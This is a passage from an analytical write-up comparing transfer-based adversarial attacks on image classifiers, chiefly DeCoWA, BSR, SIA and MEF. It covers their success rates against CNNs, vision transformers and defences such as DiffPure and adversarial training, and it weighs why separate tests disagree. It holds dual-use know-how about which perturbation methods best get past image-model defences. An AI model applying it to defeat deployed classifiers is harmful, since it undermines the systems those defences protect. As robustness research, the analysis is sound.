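| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% |

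DeCoWA's overall lead over BSR is only 0.4 points, and it depends on the defences. Summed over the 13 models, DeCoWA leads BSR by 31.1 points on the defences and 7.4 on the unseen CNNs but trails by 26.3 on the transformers and 6.4 on the surrogate. On the eight undefended models alone, BSR leads by about 3 points on average.

Compared with MI-FGSM, DeCoWA multiplies the odds of success by about 31 on CNNs but only 8 on transformers. The factors are 17 and 11 for BSR, and 9 and 10 for SIA. DeCoWA's factor on CNNs is imprecise because the attack fails on so few images, but a ceiling on CNN success can't explain why DeCoWA does worse than BSR and SIA on transformers.

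The comparison with S2IM, the strongest rival in the original DeCoWA experiments, also counts against the cross-family claim. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Lin and colleagues found that DeCoWA led S2IM by 6.9 points on transformers and 2.7 on CNNs. In the benchmark, its lead is 2.7 points on transformers and 10.8 on CNNs.

The four transformers do not all give the same result:

| Attack | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
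|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCoWA | 59.8% | 63.9% | 82.6% | 75.6% |
| BSR | 54.3% | 79.9% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| SIA | 50.0% | 76.7% | 86.5% | 83.6% |

DeCoWA leads on ViT, the original design, and trails on the three later ones. The original experiments don't show the same pattern, since DeCoWA's gain over S2IM was smallest on ViT-B/16 and among the largest on Visformer-S. The results therefore don't consistently show that warping helps most against the purest transformer.

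An attack that cuts the image into four pieces and shuffles them does better than warping on three of the four transformers. Taken alone, these results would be strong evidence against the idea that warping is especially useful for transferring attacks to transformers, but other tests of the same attacks rank them differently.

### Three tests that disagree

In August 2026, *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* also ran DeCoWA, BSR and SIA from ResNet-50. On its four transformers, DeCoWA averaged 55.6%, BSR 55.4% and SIA 53.1%. On the three unseen CNNs, DeCoWA and BSR tied at 98.3%.

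A third set of results comes from an earlier version of those published with *TransferAttack* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the public code library behind the benchmark. It used ResNet-18 as the surrogate and the same four transformers as the 2026 benchmark. DeCoWA averaged 69.2% on the transformers, ahead of SIA (64.2%) and BSR (62.9%). On three unseen CNNs, it was slightly behind, with 90.4% against 92.4% for SIA and 90.8% for BSR. One would expect this pattern from an attack that specifically helps transfer between model families, but largely the same team later found the reverse with ResNet-50.

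All three tests include ViT and PiT, so the results for these two can show whether the choice of targets is responsible:

| Test | Surrogate | DeCoWA on its surrogate | ViT: DeCoWA / BSR / SIA | PiT: DeCoWA / BSR / SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 2026 | ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 59.8 / 54.3 / 50.0% | 63.9 / 79.9 / 76.7% |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 53.3 / 48.8 / 45.6% | 59.2 / 60.7 / 59.0% |
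| *TransferAttack*, 2024 | ResNet-18 | 100% | 53.6 / 42.9 / 43.5% | 64.0 / 56.9 / 57.8% |

DeCoWA ranks first on ViT in all three tests. The results differ on PiT, where DeCoWA trails BSR by 16 points in the benchmark and by 1.5 in the August study, but leads by 7 in the 2024 results. If the tests used the same version of PiT, different targets can't fully explain this difference. Chance can't fully explain it either, because when Liang and colleagues repeated BSR five times, its success rate on any one target had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points.

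### Possible causes of the disagreement

Liang and colleagues kept the images at 299 by 299 pixels, while the benchmark shrank them to 224 by 224. ViT and PiT normally take 224-pixel images, so the larger adversarial images probably had to be shrunk, which blends neighbouring pixels and can weaken a fine pattern. An attack trained on warped copies might be weakened less by this. BSR's success rate on PiT is 19 points lower in the August study than in the benchmark, SIA's is 18 points lower and DeCoWA's only 5. But on ViT the difference between the two studies is similar for all three attacks (4 to 7 points), even though resizing should have affected both transformers.

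The two studies may also have used different weights for their ResNet-50 surrogates. Plain MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 fooled MobileNet-v2 on 82.7% of images in the August study and 53.4% in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a standard software library, because stronger data augmentation has made them more robust. If they used those weights and Liang and colleagues used the older ones, this could explain much of the difference.

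Training could also change which transformation works best. Burgert and colleagues found that a modern training recipe made ResNet-50 much better at recognising images cut into pieces and shuffled. A surrogate trained this way should give more useful gradients on BSR's shuffled copies. It would also depend less on local shape, so a warp would have less of that dependence to correct. These two effects would explain BSR's success in the benchmark, though again not why the difference appears on PiT and not on ViT.

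Another clue is that DeCoWA fooled its own surrogate 92.6% of the time in the benchmark, the lowest rate among the 19 transformations. It fooled each of the three unseen CNNs more often than the surrogate. DeCoWA uses gradients only from warped copies, so it does not directly ensure that the unwarped image fools the surrogate, and ten iterations may be too few against a more robust network.

The direct effect of those failures is probably too small to explain the result on PiT. Suppose every image that failed on the surrogate also failed on PiT. Success among the remaining images would then be 63.9/0.926 = 69.0% for DeCoWA and, by the same calculation, 80.7% for BSR, still a gap of nearly 12 points. However, an attack that stops too early may have a weaker effect even on the images that do fool the surrogate, and this calculation doesn't account for that.

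The benchmark's targeted results offer some support for this explanation. With 300 iterations, DeCoWA made the surrogate predict the chosen label for every image. It averaged 30.9% on the transformers, slightly ahead of BSR's 30.1%, and 19.2% on the unseen CNNs, behind BSR's 22.7%. Its large deficit on transformers disappeared even though the surrogate and target models were the same. However, DeCoWA still trailed by 4.4 points on PiT, and targeted attacks differ in more than the number of iterations, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

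Implementation differences seem less likely to matter much. Lin and colleagues released DeCoWA through the library that Wang and colleagues maintain, and Liang and colleagues say they kept each attack's original settings. They used a step size of 2 instead of 1.6, a small difference that applied to every attack.

Running DeCoWA and BSR from both versions of ResNet-50, at both image sizes and for 10, 50 and 300 iterations, would separate most of these causes. For now, the benchmark's result for transformers looks like the exception. Liang and colleagues also used DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and MobileNet-v2 as surrogates, and DeCoWA beat BSR on transformers by 0.7, 3.3 and 1.6 points respectively. It also led in the tests by Guo and colleagues and by Liu, Ye and colleagues. In all, DeCoWA beat BSR on transformers in eight of nine combinations of study and surrogate, although one of the eight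 was nearly a tie and some of the studies probably share code.

DeCoWA compares less favourably with SIA. In the August study, it beat SIA on transformers by 9 points with MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate and 2 with ResNet-50, but lost by about 1 with DenseNet-121 and 2 with Inception-v3. Any advantage of warping on transformers therefore depends on the surrogate and the competing attack.

### Results against defences

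The benchmark includes five defences. Three are the purifiers HGD, NRP and DiffPure. The fourth, AT, is a network trained on adversarial images. The fifth, randomised smoothing (RS), classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The table again gives success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | AT | RS | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
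| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.4% | 17.9% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| TIM | 41.7% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| SIA | 44.0% | 32.1% | 79.5% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| BSR | 44.8% | 33.2% | 84.7% | 76.3% | 32.4% |
| DeCoWA | 50.5% | 43.1% | 90.1% | 77.5% | 41.3% |

DeCoWA beats BSR and SIA on all five. The first two columns need a correction, because even I-FGSM, which hardly transfers, succeeds on 39.7% of images against AT and 26.2% against RS. The defended networks probably misclassify most of these images anyway. Relative to I-FGSM, DeCoWA adds 10.8 points on AT and 16.9 on RS, roughly twice what BSR adds (5.1 and 7.0).

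This advantage seems to be the more dependable benefit of warping because, unlike the result on transformers, it also appears in the earlier results from *TransferAttack*. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, DeCoWA beat BSR by 5 to 8 points on all four defences tested there (DiffPure was not among them).

TIM's results suggest that DeCoWA's advantage could come from coarser perturbations. TIM does worse than MI-FGSM on undefended networks but more than doubles its success against DiffPure. TIM's smoothing makes the perturbation coarser, and coarse patterns may be harder to remove. DeCoWA could produce them too, because averaging over displaced copies spreads out each change. Comparing the spatial frequencies in perturbations from DeCoWA and BSR would test this explanation. If coarseness is the reason, the advantage has little to do with shape or with resemblance to a transformer.

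OPS beats DeCoWA against all five defences and reaches 88.9% against DiffPure. STM and L2T, which don't use DeCoWA's warps, also do slightly better than DeCoWA against DiffPure and NRP.

### What the benchmark doesn't control

The benchmark uses the same CNN as the surrogate for all input transformations. Wang and colleagues use a ViT surrogate only for attacks that modify a transformer's internal calculations, so the benchmark can't show whether DeCoWA helps attacks transfer from transformers to CNNs. In the video experiments by Lin and colleagues, the gains were larger in that direction.

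The benchmark also doesn't equalise computation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation their attacks use, but don't include this in their own results. In timings by Liang and colleagues, OPS used 200 copies per iteration and L2T up to 225, while BSR and SIA used 20. Over ten iterations, that is at least 2,000 gradients per image for OPS, compared with 300 for DeCoWA. L2T's lead over BSR on transformers was 27 points in their study but only 2.5 in the benchmark, so such settings may change the results a great deal. The ranks of the two search-based attacks are therefore weak evidence of how good their transformations are for a given amount of computation.

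The eight undefended models all date from 2021 or earlier. They include no recent large transformer and no modern CNN such as ConvNeXt. Testing a modern CNN would show whether how well an attack transfers depends on the type of network or on how it was trained.

### A strong attack without a warp

Maximin expected flatness (MEF), the best of the benchmark's gradient-based attacks, averages 77.5% overall, which is 3.1 points higher than DeCoWA and higher than every input transformation except OPS. MEF uses no warp or other geometric change. Like RAP, it searches for flat regions of high loss.

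*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* distinguishes two ways to measure how flat the loss is around an image. Worst-case flatness uses the largest difference in loss between the image and any nearby point, while average-case flatness uses the mean difference. If the loss is 5 at the image and 5, 5, 5 and 1 at four nearby points, the largest difference is 4 and the mean difference is 1.

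Qiu and colleagues, who designed MEF, argue that attacks that follow the worst point keep jumping between sensitive spots, while attacks that follow the average settle too early on a mediocre plateau. They tested both kinds on 100 images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target. Once success had levelled off, the similarity between successive gradients was 0.10 to 0.25 for the worst-case attacks and 0.38 to 0.88 for the average-case ones. This confirms that the worst-case attacks change direction more, but not that these changes limit transfer.

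MEF combines the two measures by looking for the worst neighbourhood instead of the worst point. In the notation used for RAP, its aim is roughly

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[ J(f(x + \delta + n + u), y) \big].$$

The shift $n$ selects a neighbourhood near the adversarial image, and the average over small random changes $u$ measures the loss there. The attack raises the loss in the neighbourhood where this average is lowest. MEF uses gradients to find such neighbourhoods and reuses gradients between the inner and outer steps, which halves the computation. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, it beat PGN, previously the best flatness attack, by 4% with half the computation and by 8% with equal computation.

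In the benchmark, MEF's average success rate is 93.6% on the three CNNs, 81.6% on the four transformers and 60.3% on the five defences. It scores 3 points lower than DeCoWA on CNNs, 11 points higher on transformers and about the same on defences. Compared with MI-FGSM, it multiplies the odds of success by about 15 on both CNNs and transformers. An attack can therefore transfer well to transformers by resisting small changes in pixel values, without bending local shapes or using any other technique aimed at a particular family of models.

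MEF's success doesn't show that flatness also explains why DeCoWA works. RAP optimizes for flatness too but averages only 43.1% on the same transformers, perhaps because it was designed for 400 iterations and the benchmark's standard is ten. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating attacks from different categories as competitors, because an attacker can combine them. The benchmark doesn't test such combinations, so it doesn't show how much adding a warp would improve MEF, or whether the improvement would be larger on transformers than on CNNs.
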